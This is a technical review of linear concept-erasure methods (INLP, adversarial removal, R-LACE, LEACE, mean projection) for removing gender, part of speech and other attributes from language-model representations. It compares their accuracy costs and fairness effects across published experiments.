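| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 74.7% → 74.7% | 75.2% |

In the 2020 experiment, the root mean square TPR gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 for bag-of-words, from 0.184 to 0.089 for FastText and from 0.184 to 0.095 for BERT.

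Only the FastText result was similar both times. In the rerun, the rise for bag-of-words became a slight fall, and the loss for BERT disappeared. The rerun's BERT classifier was already six points worse before erasure, so it may not have been using the occupation information that INLP removed in 2020. Neither BERT figure is a safe estimate of how much INLP reduces performance in general.

In the rerun, mean projection removed 28 directions, one for the difference between women and men in each occupation. On FastText, this lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while removing INLP's 150 directions lowered it by 4.3. Mean projection also left a slightly smaller TPR gap on FastText (0.092 against 0.103), but INLP left the smaller gap on BERT (0.065 against 0.087).

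The bag-of-words classifier also shows some of what INLP removes, because each of its weights belongs to a word. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked words by how much their weights changed. "Ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" came first, but the top ten also included "specializes", "english" and "practices", at least two of which describe people's work. The weights of words that the researchers considered gendered changed only 1.23 times as much as the average for the whole vocabulary, so the edit affected much besides openly gendered language.

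### How many directions does gender need?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, based partly on an experiment with GloVe word vectors. They took 7,500 words close to "he" and 7,500 close to "she", which a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" and "mother" minus "father", reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

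This shows that learned directions work better than hand-picked ones, but it does not show that many are needed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, from the same vectors, and accuracy fell to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The additional rounds also gave no extra protection against a nonlinear classifier, which still recovered gender somewhat more often after INLP than after mean projection.

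INLP also changed more of the space than mean projection did. Ravfogel and colleagues had listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after INLP and judged the changes harmless. INLP changed 43 of these 120 neighbours, and mean projection changed 8. For 22 gendered first names, INLP changed 56 of 66 neighbours, and mean projection changed 24. After mean projection, the nearest neighbours of "robert" were still "richard", "william" and "james". After INLP, the nearest was "pattinson", the surname of an actor.

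The difference in dimensions is larger for labels with many values. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT where the label was one of 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The 360 dimensions INLP removed apparently did not fully contain the 17 that mattered, since INLP never computes the cross-covariance and only approximates it through its probes.

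### The case that extra rounds do no harm

Ravfogel and colleagues argued mathematically that INLP does little damage. One round shortens the distance between two representations by no more than the difference in their positions along v. Two biographies that the probe scores equally stay the same distance apart.

The bound suggests that one round removes little, but the losses add up over many rounds. The removed directions are orthogonal, so the squared distance between two representations falls by the sum of their squared differences along those directions. Removing 300 random orthogonal directions from BERT's 768-dimensional space would reduce the squared distance between any two representations by 39% on average, even though the directions were chosen without regard to gender.

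More surprisingly, INLP seemed to improve the GloVe vectors. After 35 rounds, the correlation between vector similarity and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on the SimLex-999 test. It also rose by 0.044 to 0.104 on three other tests. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words have a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, but found the result puzzling because a projection can only lose information.

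Haghighatkhah and colleagues found a different explanation. Most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when the classifier's accuracy on gender was already near chance. They then removed random directions instead, with a higher chance of picking directions in which the vectors vary more.

| Directions removed from GloVe | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| Mean projection only | 0.385 |
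| 35 random directions | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Removing random directions alone reproduces most of the improvement, and removing them after mean projection reproduces nearly all of it. The gain therefore comes mainly from having fewer dimensions. It is not evidence that INLP removes only gender, and it may not carry over to tasks that depend on the removed dimensions.

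INLP also did better than mean projection on two of three tests of whether male and female names are associated with stereotyped topics, such as career and family. Removing random directions after mean projection matched INLP's average on one of those two tests and came close on the other.

### Damage from correlation and damage from the number of dimensions

An eraser can harm a task by removing information that correlates with the label, or simply by removing many dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions helps distinguish these causes, because it should do much less harm if correlation is the cause and about as much if the number of dimensions is.

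Dobrzeniecka and colleagues made this comparison when they repeated Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing experiments on BERT. They erased three grammatical properties in turn. Without erasure, BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94.1%.

| | Syntactic dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label values | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
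| Accuracy after INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy after as many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Directions removed by LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy after as many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

INLP removed 779 directions for syntactic dependency, more than BERT's 768 coordinates, which is possible because the directions overlap. The test representations originally occupied 739 independent dimensions, of which INLP left 110 and LEACE left 708. With only 110 left, word prediction collapses regardless of which directions are removed. For syntactic dependency and fine part of speech, removing random directions reduced accuracy even more than INLP did, so INLP's loss of accuracy isn't evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE's losses are much smaller, but removing random directions cannot account for them.

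For coarse part of speech, INLP's 21-point loss can be roughly divided by source. Removing 240 random directions caused a loss of about 4 points. LEACE also caused a loss of about 4, and mean projection about 7, so making the label linearly unreadable accounts for roughly 4 to 7 points. The remaining 10 to 13 points probably come from directions that correlate with part of speech but that guardedness did not require INLP to remove. This division is approximate because such losses need not add up. Despite INLP's larger loss, a probe could still identify part of speech with 33.9% accuracy after it, slightly above the 31.8% from guessing the majority class. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy was 25.9%.

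Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. For syntactic dependency, accuracy recovered to 96.6% after LEACE and 96.8% after mean projection, but only to 87.1% after INLP. The roughly ten-point gap must come from INLP removing information that the dependency labels do not contain.

INLP's results can also vary between runs, because the probes' random starting weights affect how many rounds it needs. For fine part of speech, Elazar and colleagues had measured 12.3% accuracy after INLP and 56.5% after removing the same number of random directions, which suggested that BERT relies on the property. In the repeat, INLP needed more rounds, and removing the matching number of random directions reduced accuracy to 4.9%, so the comparison no longer suggested that BERT relies on the property.

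## Why trained probes pick up the wrong features, in nullspace projection and adversarial removal

INLP edits a network's representations without changing the network itself. Adversarial removal, an older approach, trains the network so that its representations don't reveal the attribute. Both methods rely on a trained probe to find gender, and both can target the wrong features if the probe uses those of a correlated attribute such as occupation.

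### A game between an encoder and an adversary

Adversarial removal trains three components together. An encoder h turns a text x into a representation h(x). A task classifier c predicts, say, occupation from that representation, and an adversary a predicts gender from it. If L is a loss, the adversary minimises

L(a(h(x)), gender),

while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), occupation) − λ L(a(h(x)), gender).

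The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary makes mistakes, and λ sets the size of this effect. Most implementations put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on the way back. Gradients determine how each component adjusts its weights, so a single training run can improve the adversary while training the encoder to increase the adversary's errors.

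Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute such as gender is gone when the adversary ends up at chance. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's emoji had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the tweet author's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age group. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, balanced so that chance was 50% for every label and the task label was uncorrelated with the attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier to predict the attribute from its output, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

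For race and sentiment, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time and the fresh classifier 56.0% after 50 passes through the data. The other pairs gave similar results, with every adversary near 50%.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
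| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race signal in the sentiment network but very little of the gender or age signal. New classifiers trained on 90% of the training tweets still identified the attribute in the other 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Overfitting therefore does not explain the remaining signal, since the attribute was still detectable in the tweets the encoder was trained on.

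A more likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. If that adversary detects gender along one direction, the encoder can move gender to another, and the adversary has to start learning again. The fresh classifier can learn to detect gender more easily because the encoder is no longer changing.

Making the adversary stronger helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn its task, and with λ = 5 its sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%.

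They also ran the experiment with race correlated with sentiment in the training data. They trained and tested the fresh classifier on balanced data so that it could not guess race from sentiment. After adversarial training, it recovered race with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.0% in the balanced experiment. Most of the larger adversaries and larger values of λ made removal less effective. Using five adversaries lowered recovery only to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 71.5%. Removing race would account for some of that drop, since race helps to predict sentiment in such data.

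A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, tested whether the gender and age leakage would matter outside the original tweets. Fresh classifiers identified the gender of new authors from the same collection with 53.7% accuracy and their age group with 53.5%. Accuracy for gender was 52.6% and 50.7% on two other sets of tweets, and at or below 50% on blogs, reviews and other social media. Accuracy for age was also near chance, except on blogs, where it was 55.1%. The classifiers had apparently learned quirks of one sample. However, they found much the same when they used no adversary, so their result is little evidence of how well adversarial removal works. They also did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg had recovered with 59.7% accuracy from 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

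### R-LACE, the linear version of the game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, restrict the game so that it has a dependable solution. The representations stay fixed, and the only move available against the probe is an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ L(θ·Px, gender).

The probe's weights θ minimise the loss, and the projection P maximises it. For least-squares probes, the solution is a formula: when removing one direction, P should remove the covariance between the representation and the label, which is the direction that LEACE and mean projection also neutralise. Logistic regression has no such formula, and the search for P is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) therefore allows all such averages too.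 It alternates between gradient steps for the probe and the matrix, and returns the matrix to the permitted set after each step. In practice, the matrix ends up close to a true projection.

The main finding was that removing one direction is enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender. On GloVe word vectors, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to almost 50% after R-LACE removed one direction, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. The *Bias in Bios* experiment used BERT representations without further training, compressed to 300 dimensions, and refitted the occupation classifier after each erasure. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

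| Erasure | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |

In the two rows with 100 directions, R-LACE and INLP each removed a third of the space, but INLP lowered occupation accuracy by 7.2 points and R-LACE by 1.9. The number of directions can account for about two of the points INLP lost. The rest must come from the particular directions that its probes identified for removal. But when BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict occupation, 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, perhaps because such a network encodes it so strongly that occupation can still be predicted after the removal.

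Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to predict occupation with a conventional adversary, and the result was far worse than in the tweet experiments. The adversaries' accuracy fell to near chance during training, but fresh probes then identified gender with 99.2% accuracy when the adversary had been linear and 99.6% when it had a hidden layer, compared with 96.9% for a network trained without an adversary. The TPR gap did not shrink either. R-LACE avoids this because it projects fixed vectors and so cannot move gender information to a new place. Any gender information it fails to remove stays where it was, and the next probe can find it.

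### Features that a concept causes

Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, offer an explanation of why INLP and adversarial removal both choose poor directions. By their definition, a gender eraser should remove the coordinates of the representation that are *concept-causal* for gender, meaning those whose values would change if the person's gender were changed and the text edited to match. A coordinate that responds to "she" and "he" is concept-causal. One that responds to "ward" and "patients" is not, even though it predicts gender in this dataset, because it would stay the same if the nurse were a man.

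For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues treat all other coordinates as features of the main task, here occupation. An eraser succeeds if it removes the concept-causal features and leaves the task features intact. They accept that some gender information may remain in practice, and consider damage to the task features more serious. Applying the definition requires knowing how a text would read if the concept had a different value. This is fairly clear for negation or sentence length, but not for gender in a biography, as *Bias in Bios* pointed out about its own edited texts.

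### Why a probe uses occupation when gender is enough

Researchers already knew that a probe will use correlated features if they improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may use them even when they cannot improve it. They chose conditions that should make it as easy as possible for a gender probe to use only gender features. The representation is frozen and *disentangled*, meaning that some coordinates hold only gender features and the others only task features, and the gender features alone classify gender perfectly.

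The result concerns max-margin classifiers, which separate two groups with the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples. That distance is the margin, and the nearest examples are the margin points. Suppose a clean probe, one that uses only gender features, has margin points whose occupation features also happen to separate women from men. By the lemma, the max-margin probe will then give occupation some weight, even if occupation doesn't separate women from men in the rest of the data.

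In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis w is occupation and the vertical axis z is gender. Female nurses are at (1, 1) and men in the other job are at (−1, −1). The exceptions to this pattern have stronger gender features, with women in the other job at (−1, 3) and male nurses at (1, −3). The line z = 0 separates women from men perfectly with a margin of 1, because the closest groups, female nurses and men in the other job, are each one unit away.

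Tilting the probe by a small angle θ gives it weights of sin θ on occupation and cos θ on gender. Female nurses are then at distance cos θ + sin θ from the boundary. At 10 degrees, this is 0.985 + 0.174 = 1.158, so the margin has grown. The women in the other job move closer to the boundary, but they started three units away and are still at 2.78. The men's distances change in the same way. The margin keeps growing until the tilt reaches 45 degrees, where all four groups are √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The best probe in this example therefore relies on occupation exactly as much as on gender, although gender alone already classified everyone correctly.

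The general proof uses the same tradeoff. A small tilt loses distance on the gender side in proportion to the square of the angle, but gains distance on the occupation side in proportion to the angle. A small enough tilt therefore always moves the margin points farther from the boundary, and examples beyond them can lose some distance without reducing the margin. With only one gender coordinate, the condition on the margin points is necessary as well as sufficient.

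The condition is easy to meet in correlated data, because a larger group is likely to have more members near the boundary by chance. If most women in the data are nurses, the women nearest to the boundary will tend to be nurses too.

Logistic regression on separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough, even though few people train probes explicitly to maximise the margin. Least squares also produces the tilt in the example, giving the two coordinates equal weights because half their sum is exactly 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

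### What the tilted probe does to INLP

INLP projects the representations at right angles to its probe's weights. With equal weights on w and z, the new occupation coordinate is (w − z)/2. An occupation classifier that used only w before, and so treated women and men alike, now gets these scores if it stays frozen:

| Group | Occupation score before | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0 |
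| Male nurses | 1 | 2 |
| Women in the other job | −1 | −2 |
| Men in the other job | −1 | 0 |

Before the edit, every nurse had the same score. Afterwards, a nurse's score depends on gender, and female nurses are indistinguishable from men in the other job. A female nurse whose gender coordinate was 2 instead of 1 would end up at −0.5, and the classifier would assign her to the wrong occupation. Kumar and colleagues call this effect "mixing" and prove that INLP's first round causes it whenever the probe gives weight to both kinds of features. Later rounds cannot undo it, because a projection discards information.

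In an extreme case, the probe uses only occupation features, so the first round of removal damages those and leaves the gender features it was meant to remove untouched. The paper describes this case as unlikely, because occupation would have to separate the genders perfectly and with a wider margin than any combination of features that includes gender.

By the last part of the theorem, enough rounds can reduce every representation to zero. Each round shortens the representations as long as its probe finds a direction that earlier rounds have not removed and in which the representations still have nonzero components. In the example, this takes two rounds. After the first, the average occupation score is −0.4 for women and 0.4 for men, so a second probe can still predict gender, and removing its direction leaves only zero vectors.

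This result about INLP's limit is weaker than it sounds, because any procedure that keeps removing new directions from a finite-dimensional space will eventually empty it, whatever the directions mean. Users stop INLP earlier, when its probe's accuracy falls to chance. In the experiments with real text, the vectors became shorter but did not go to zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the representations held other features, which INLP left in place because they were unrelated to the concept. The practical question is whether INLP removes the task features before it stops.

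### Why the adversary may not notice

The same lemma applies to adversarial removal, with the roles of gender and occupation swapped. If gender separates the margin points of a clean occupation classifier, a max-margin occupation classifier will give some weight to gender. Suppose a trainable linear encoder turns the frozen features into a single number, which the task classifier uses as its input. A clean encoder computes this number from occupation features only. Adding a little gender to it moves female nurses and men in the other job farther from the boundary, which widens the margin.

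Both encoders give every nurse a score above zero and everyone else a score below zero. The adversary in the proof can only multiply that score by a constant, so its gender predictions, and therefore its accuracy, are the same for both encoders. But the second encoder gives different scores to two nurses who differ only in gender, and monitoring the adversary's accuracy would not reveal this.

Equal accuracy does not show that training will favor the second encoder, because the encoder is trained on the adversary's loss, not its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also prove that training favors it, but only under further assumptions. At the margin points of the clean task classifier, the two labels must coincide, so the nurses there are all women and the others all men. The gender features must also help the task classifier at its margin points more than they help the adversary at its own. Under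 these conditions, adding a little gender information to the clean encoder improves the combined objective, so the clean encoder is not a stable end point of training.

This proof covers less than the one for INLP. It reduces the encoder's output to one number, whereas an adversary in a real network can combine hundreds of coordinates and might detect a difference that the proof's adversary cannot. The proof does show that an encoder can retain gender because doing so widens the task margin, not only because of the moving-target problem in the tweet experiments.

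### Tests on classifiers that do not use the concept

Checking whether an eraser has removed the right features is normally hard, because nobody knows which ones a network uses. Kumar and colleagues got around this by training a classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept label, such as tweets by women, so that gender could not help it predict anything. A good eraser should leave this classifier's performance unchanged. They used three real datasets and an artificial one.

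| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Length of the sentence |

The researchers encoded the real text with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The artificial sentences consisted of ten random words, and the longer ones also had the word "pad" added ten times, which changed only their length. For each dataset, the researchers varied κ (kappa), the share of examples in which the two labels agree. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 each determines the other.

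They then froze the encoder and classifier and ran INLP on data with a chosen κ. On MultiNLI, the classifier fell to random guessing at every κ above 0.5. On both Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% accuracy. INLP did not cause this collapse on the real data at κ = 0.5. On the artificial sentences, accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, but fell sooner when κ was higher. Retraining the task classifier after each round did not prevent the decline.

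The probes' accuracy fits this explanation. In the first round at κ = 0.5, a probe for the concept was right about half the time, which suggests that the clean representations contained little information about it. At higher κ, the probe's accuracy rose in step with κ, so it must have been relying on the task features, which INLP then removed. The same experiment shows that amnesic probing can wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept.

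To measure how far a classifier relies on the concept, Kumar and colleagues define a *spuriousness score*. It looks only at examples that break the pattern, such as contradictions without negation words. If Acc is the tested classifier's accuracy on these examples and Acc* is that of a clean classifier, the score is

ψ = |1 − Acc/Acc*|.

A classifier with 60% accuracy where a clean one has 80% would score 0.25. Because the score is an absolute value, a classifier that does better than the clean one also gets a positive score, so the score measures difference from a clean classifier more than reliance itself. For the artificial sentences, the researchers also measured reliance directly by changing the length of a sentence and recording how much the predicted probability moved. Across the adversarial experiments, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the spuriousness score, or 0.95 when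 the labels contained more noise.

Stopping INLP early to save the task features did not help. At κ = 0.8 on the artificial sentences, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP started. The classifier's weights had not changed, but the projections had mixed length into the coordinates it used, as the gender coordinate entered the nurses' scores above. Early probes had spuriousness scores close to 1, so they relied heavily on task features from the start.

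For adversarial removal, the researchers trained the encoder, task classifier and adversary together for 20 passes, using the λ that removed the concept best, and compared the result with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every κ, but the score stayed well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, it did not reduce the score significantly. On the artificial sentences, the score was zero after ordinary training and positive after adversarial training.

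During adversarial training on MultiNLI, the negation probe's accuracy stalled close to κ instead of falling to 50%. We would expect this accuracy even if negation had been completely removed from the representation, because a probe that identifies contradictions can guess "negation" for each of them and be right in a share κ of cases. But a representation that still contains negation could give the same accuracy, and here the spuriousness score shows that the classifier was still relying on negation. A probe accuracy of 50% or κ therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training has worked.

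In a final test, the adversarial method started from a clean classifier, and the classifier's spuriousness score rose. The adversary may not be the only cause, because the second stage of training used correlated data, and the lemma implies that ordinary training on such data can also teach a classifier to use the concept. The artificial sentences are better evidence that the adversary itself raises the score, since ordinary training on them gave a score of zero.

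Kumar and colleagues also question the standard in Elazar and Goldberg's earlier tweet experiments, which counted adversarial removal as a failure if a fresh classifier could recover the attribute. A network may carry a feature without using it, so recovery does not show that the task classifier depends on the attribute. This objection is reasonable if the goal is a fair classifier, but a hospital that shares representations and wants to hide the presence of chest tubes does need to prevent a fresh classifier from recovering it.

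### What carries over to erasers that train no probe

The theorems assume frozen, disentangled features. INLP also failed in experiments that did not make this assumption, so disentanglement probably does not cause the failure. If the features overlap, removing one damages the other even when the probe picks up only the intended feature. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways.

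Some versions of INLP already include one remedy, which is to train each probe on examples from a single task class. A probe trained only on nurses gains nothing from a feature that only separates nurses from everyone else. Kumar and colleagues train this way when they need a clean probe for comparison, and the original INLP experiments on race and sentiment did so in every round. INLP still removed sentiment information in those experiments at the higher ratios, so tilted probes cannot be the only source of damage.

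LEACE, mean projection and SAL don't train a probe, so the margin lemma does not apply to them. A group's average weights all its members equally, whether or not they are near a boundary. At least for a label with two values, these methods also work in a single step, so they can't keep removing directions until none are left.

Gender and occupation can still mix through the group means. Suppose that the four groups have the same shares as in the earlier two-axis example, with 80% of the women and 20% of the men working as nurses. The average woman is then at (0.6, 1.4) and the average man at (−0.6, −1.4), so the direction between them again includes occupation. After LEACE, the occupation coordinate is 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses, and −1.6 for women and −0.4 for men in the other job. A frozen occupation classifier still gets everyone right, whereas one round of INLP left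 it unable to classify 80% of people. But the classifier now scores women and men in the same job differently, and the projection cannot be reversed.

The collapse on clean classifiers also returns, this time because of the guarantee. If a representation encodes negation only through contradiction, the difference between the averages of the two negation groups lies along the contradiction direction, apart from sampling error. The same thing happened in the two-axis example when the representation encoded gender only through occupation. At any κ above 0.5, the eraser has to remove the contradiction direction completely, so no linear probe can then learn to recognise contradictions.

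Linear guardedness is therefore a different requirement from cleanness in the sense of Kumar and colleagues. If κ is 0.8, a representation that contained a person's occupation and no separate trace of gender would be clean, but it would not be linearly guarded, because a linear probe could still guess gender with 80% accuracy. It could meet both requirements only if occupation and gender were uncorrelated in the data.

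## How much occupation information single-step erasure costs

In the two-axis example, erasing gender in a single step lowers occupation accuracy from 98.2% to 80.2%. On real biographies, the *LEACE* paper reports a loss of about two percentage points. The spare dimensions of a 768-coordinate representation probably explain most of the difference. Both the accuracy loss and the fairness gain depend on whether the occupation classifier is frozen or retrained.

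### LEACE on BERT's biographies

The researchers took one vector per biography from the last layer of a frozen BERT, erased gender from it, and predicted occupation with logistic regression. New logistic regression probes for gender did no better than chance after LEACE. R-LACE came close to this with an edit of similar size, but INLP did not. LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE because it needs no gradient-based search.

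| Representation | Occupation classifier | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fitted to the original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | Same classifier, frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE | Refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper's wording makes it unclear whether the classifier in the middle row (77.3%) was fitted before or after erasure. The paper first describes fitting the occupation classifier to the erased representations, but then gives 78.1% as the result of *re-fitting* it to those same representations. Fitting the same model to the same data twice would not change its accuracy by almost a point or nearly double its TPR gap, so the 77.3% almost certainly comes from a classifier fitted before erasure.

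On that reading, 0.8 points of the two-point loss come from weights that no longer suit the edited vectors, and retraining recovers them. A linear classifier can't recover the other 1.2 points, even with retraining. Not all of that remaining loss is strictly occupation information, because the original classifier could also use gender as a clue to occupation.

The fairness results depend much more on whether the classifier is refitted. With the frozen classifier, the TPR gap falls by 0.114, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women falls from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting undoes about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, leaving the gap only a fifth below its original value. In the R-LACE experiment described earlier, which also refitted the occupation classifier after each erasure, removing one direction reduced the gap by a quarter, from 0.145 to 0.109. If a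 new classifier is trained on the erased vectors, the gap is therefore likely to shrink by about a fifth to a quarter, rather than halve as it does with a frozen classifier.

### Why the gap returns after refitting

LEACE guarantees that every linear score has the same average among women as among men. This does not limit the TPR gap, which compares women and men within the same occupation and is computed from classification decisions instead of average scores.

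The frozen classifier's TPR gap shrank because its weights relied on the gender direction, which the edit removed. Refitting gave the classifier the weights that best predicted occupation from the remaining dimensions. Training does not penalise a TPR gap, so the refitted classifier will use a feature that identifies male surgeons well and female surgeons badly if doing so improves overall accuracy.

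The new gap may also be in the opposite direction. In the two-axis example, the best linear classifier before erasure recognises 98.8% of female nurses and 95.6% of male nurses, a gap of about three points in the women's favour. After erasure, it recognises 75.4% of the women and 99.7% of the men, a gap of 24 points against the women. Equalising the average score of all women and all men lowers the scores of female nurses because there are so many of them. The published figure of 0.158 is a root mean square, which has no sign, so it could reflect the old bias returning, a reversed bias in some occupations, or both.

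### What a two-point average can hide

Professors make up almost a third of *Bias in Bios*, and their share of women is close to the average for the whole dataset, so erasing gender should hardly affect them. Nurses make up about 5%. If the whole two-point loss fell on nurses, 41% of them would go from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and overall accuracy would still be 77.3%. This is an extreme case, but the overall accuracy does not rule it out. Gains for male nurses could also offset losses for female nurses, as they partly do in the two-axis example.

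*LEACE* plots the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women for each occupation before and after erasure, but gives accuracy only for all occupations together. The plot doesn't show which occupations lose accuracy, because the gap shrinks whether the worse-served group gains or the better-served group loses. If the classifier recognises 70% of male surgeons and 55% of female ones, and erasure lowers the first figure to 55%, the gap disappears without any improvement for female surgeons. The accuracies quoted earlier for INLP, mean projection and R-LACE on these biographies are also averages. Locating the loss would require the TPR for each occupation and gender, before and after erasure.

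The loss in accuracy also depends on the test set. In the two-axis example, 80% of people fit the pattern, and accuracy falls by 18 points. Fairness researchers often test on balanced data, where female and male nurses are equally common. There, the same two classifiers would score 97.2% before erasure and 87.6% after it, a loss of 9.6 points. The loss is smaller because erasure doesn't lower accuracy on people who don't fit the pattern, and balanced data includes more of them.

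### Two erasers with the same kernel

The equal-kernel theorem of Holstege and colleagues explains why the type of reader matters so much. If two projections P and P′ have the same kernel, their outputs are the same data in different coordinates, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A linear classifier can compensate for such a change by adjusting its weights. If it has weights a on the vectors P′x, then weights P′ᵀa give the same scores on the vectors Px. Every score available after one projection is therefore available after the other, so training that depends only on the scores must end at the same predictions. If the LEACE researchers had used mean projection before refitting, an unregularised classifier would again have reached 78.1%, with the same TPR gap. Both results depend on the direction they removed, not on LEACE's smaller edit.

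Both projections also leave the same information available to a retrained nonlinear reader, though what it recovers can differ from what a linear reader recovers. On chest X-rays, for instance, He and colleagues found that linear readers lost far more than nonlinear ones.

A frozen reader cannot adjust its weights, and an example in the *LEACE* paper shows how much this can matter. In the example, a representation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1, independently of the label to be erased, and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. If the first coordinate records occupation and the label is gender, only the second coordinate covaries with gender, so any eraser must map the direction (0, 1) to zero.

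An orthogonal projection erases gender by setting the second coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, the closest value to the original that contains no gender information, and the mean squared change is 1. A retrained classifier can predict occupation perfectly from the first coordinate in both cases. A frozen classifier that uses the second coordinate receives only zeros after the orthogonal projection. After LEACE, it predicts everyone's occupation correctly, whereas before erasure it could not predict occupation in the half of cases where occupation and gender cancelled out.

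A regularised classifier performs somewhere in between, and does better when the useful differences between erased vectors are large. Such classifiers are common in practice, and the widely used library scikit-learn regularises logistic regression by default.

### Erasing part of speech from every layer

The later layers of a language model process the edited vectors with their weights fixed, and erasure could harm their performance far more than that of a logistic regression. *LEACE* tests this with *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept from the input of every layer. Editing one layer's input changes what the next layer receives, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could miss part of the concept. The procedure therefore fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs that layer on the edited vectors, fits the next eraser to the layer's output, and so on through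 the last layer.

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. They compared LEACE with SAL, which they set to remove every direction that covaries with the label. As a control, they also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits it takes to encode one byte of text using the model. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies and ignores context.

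| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
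| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

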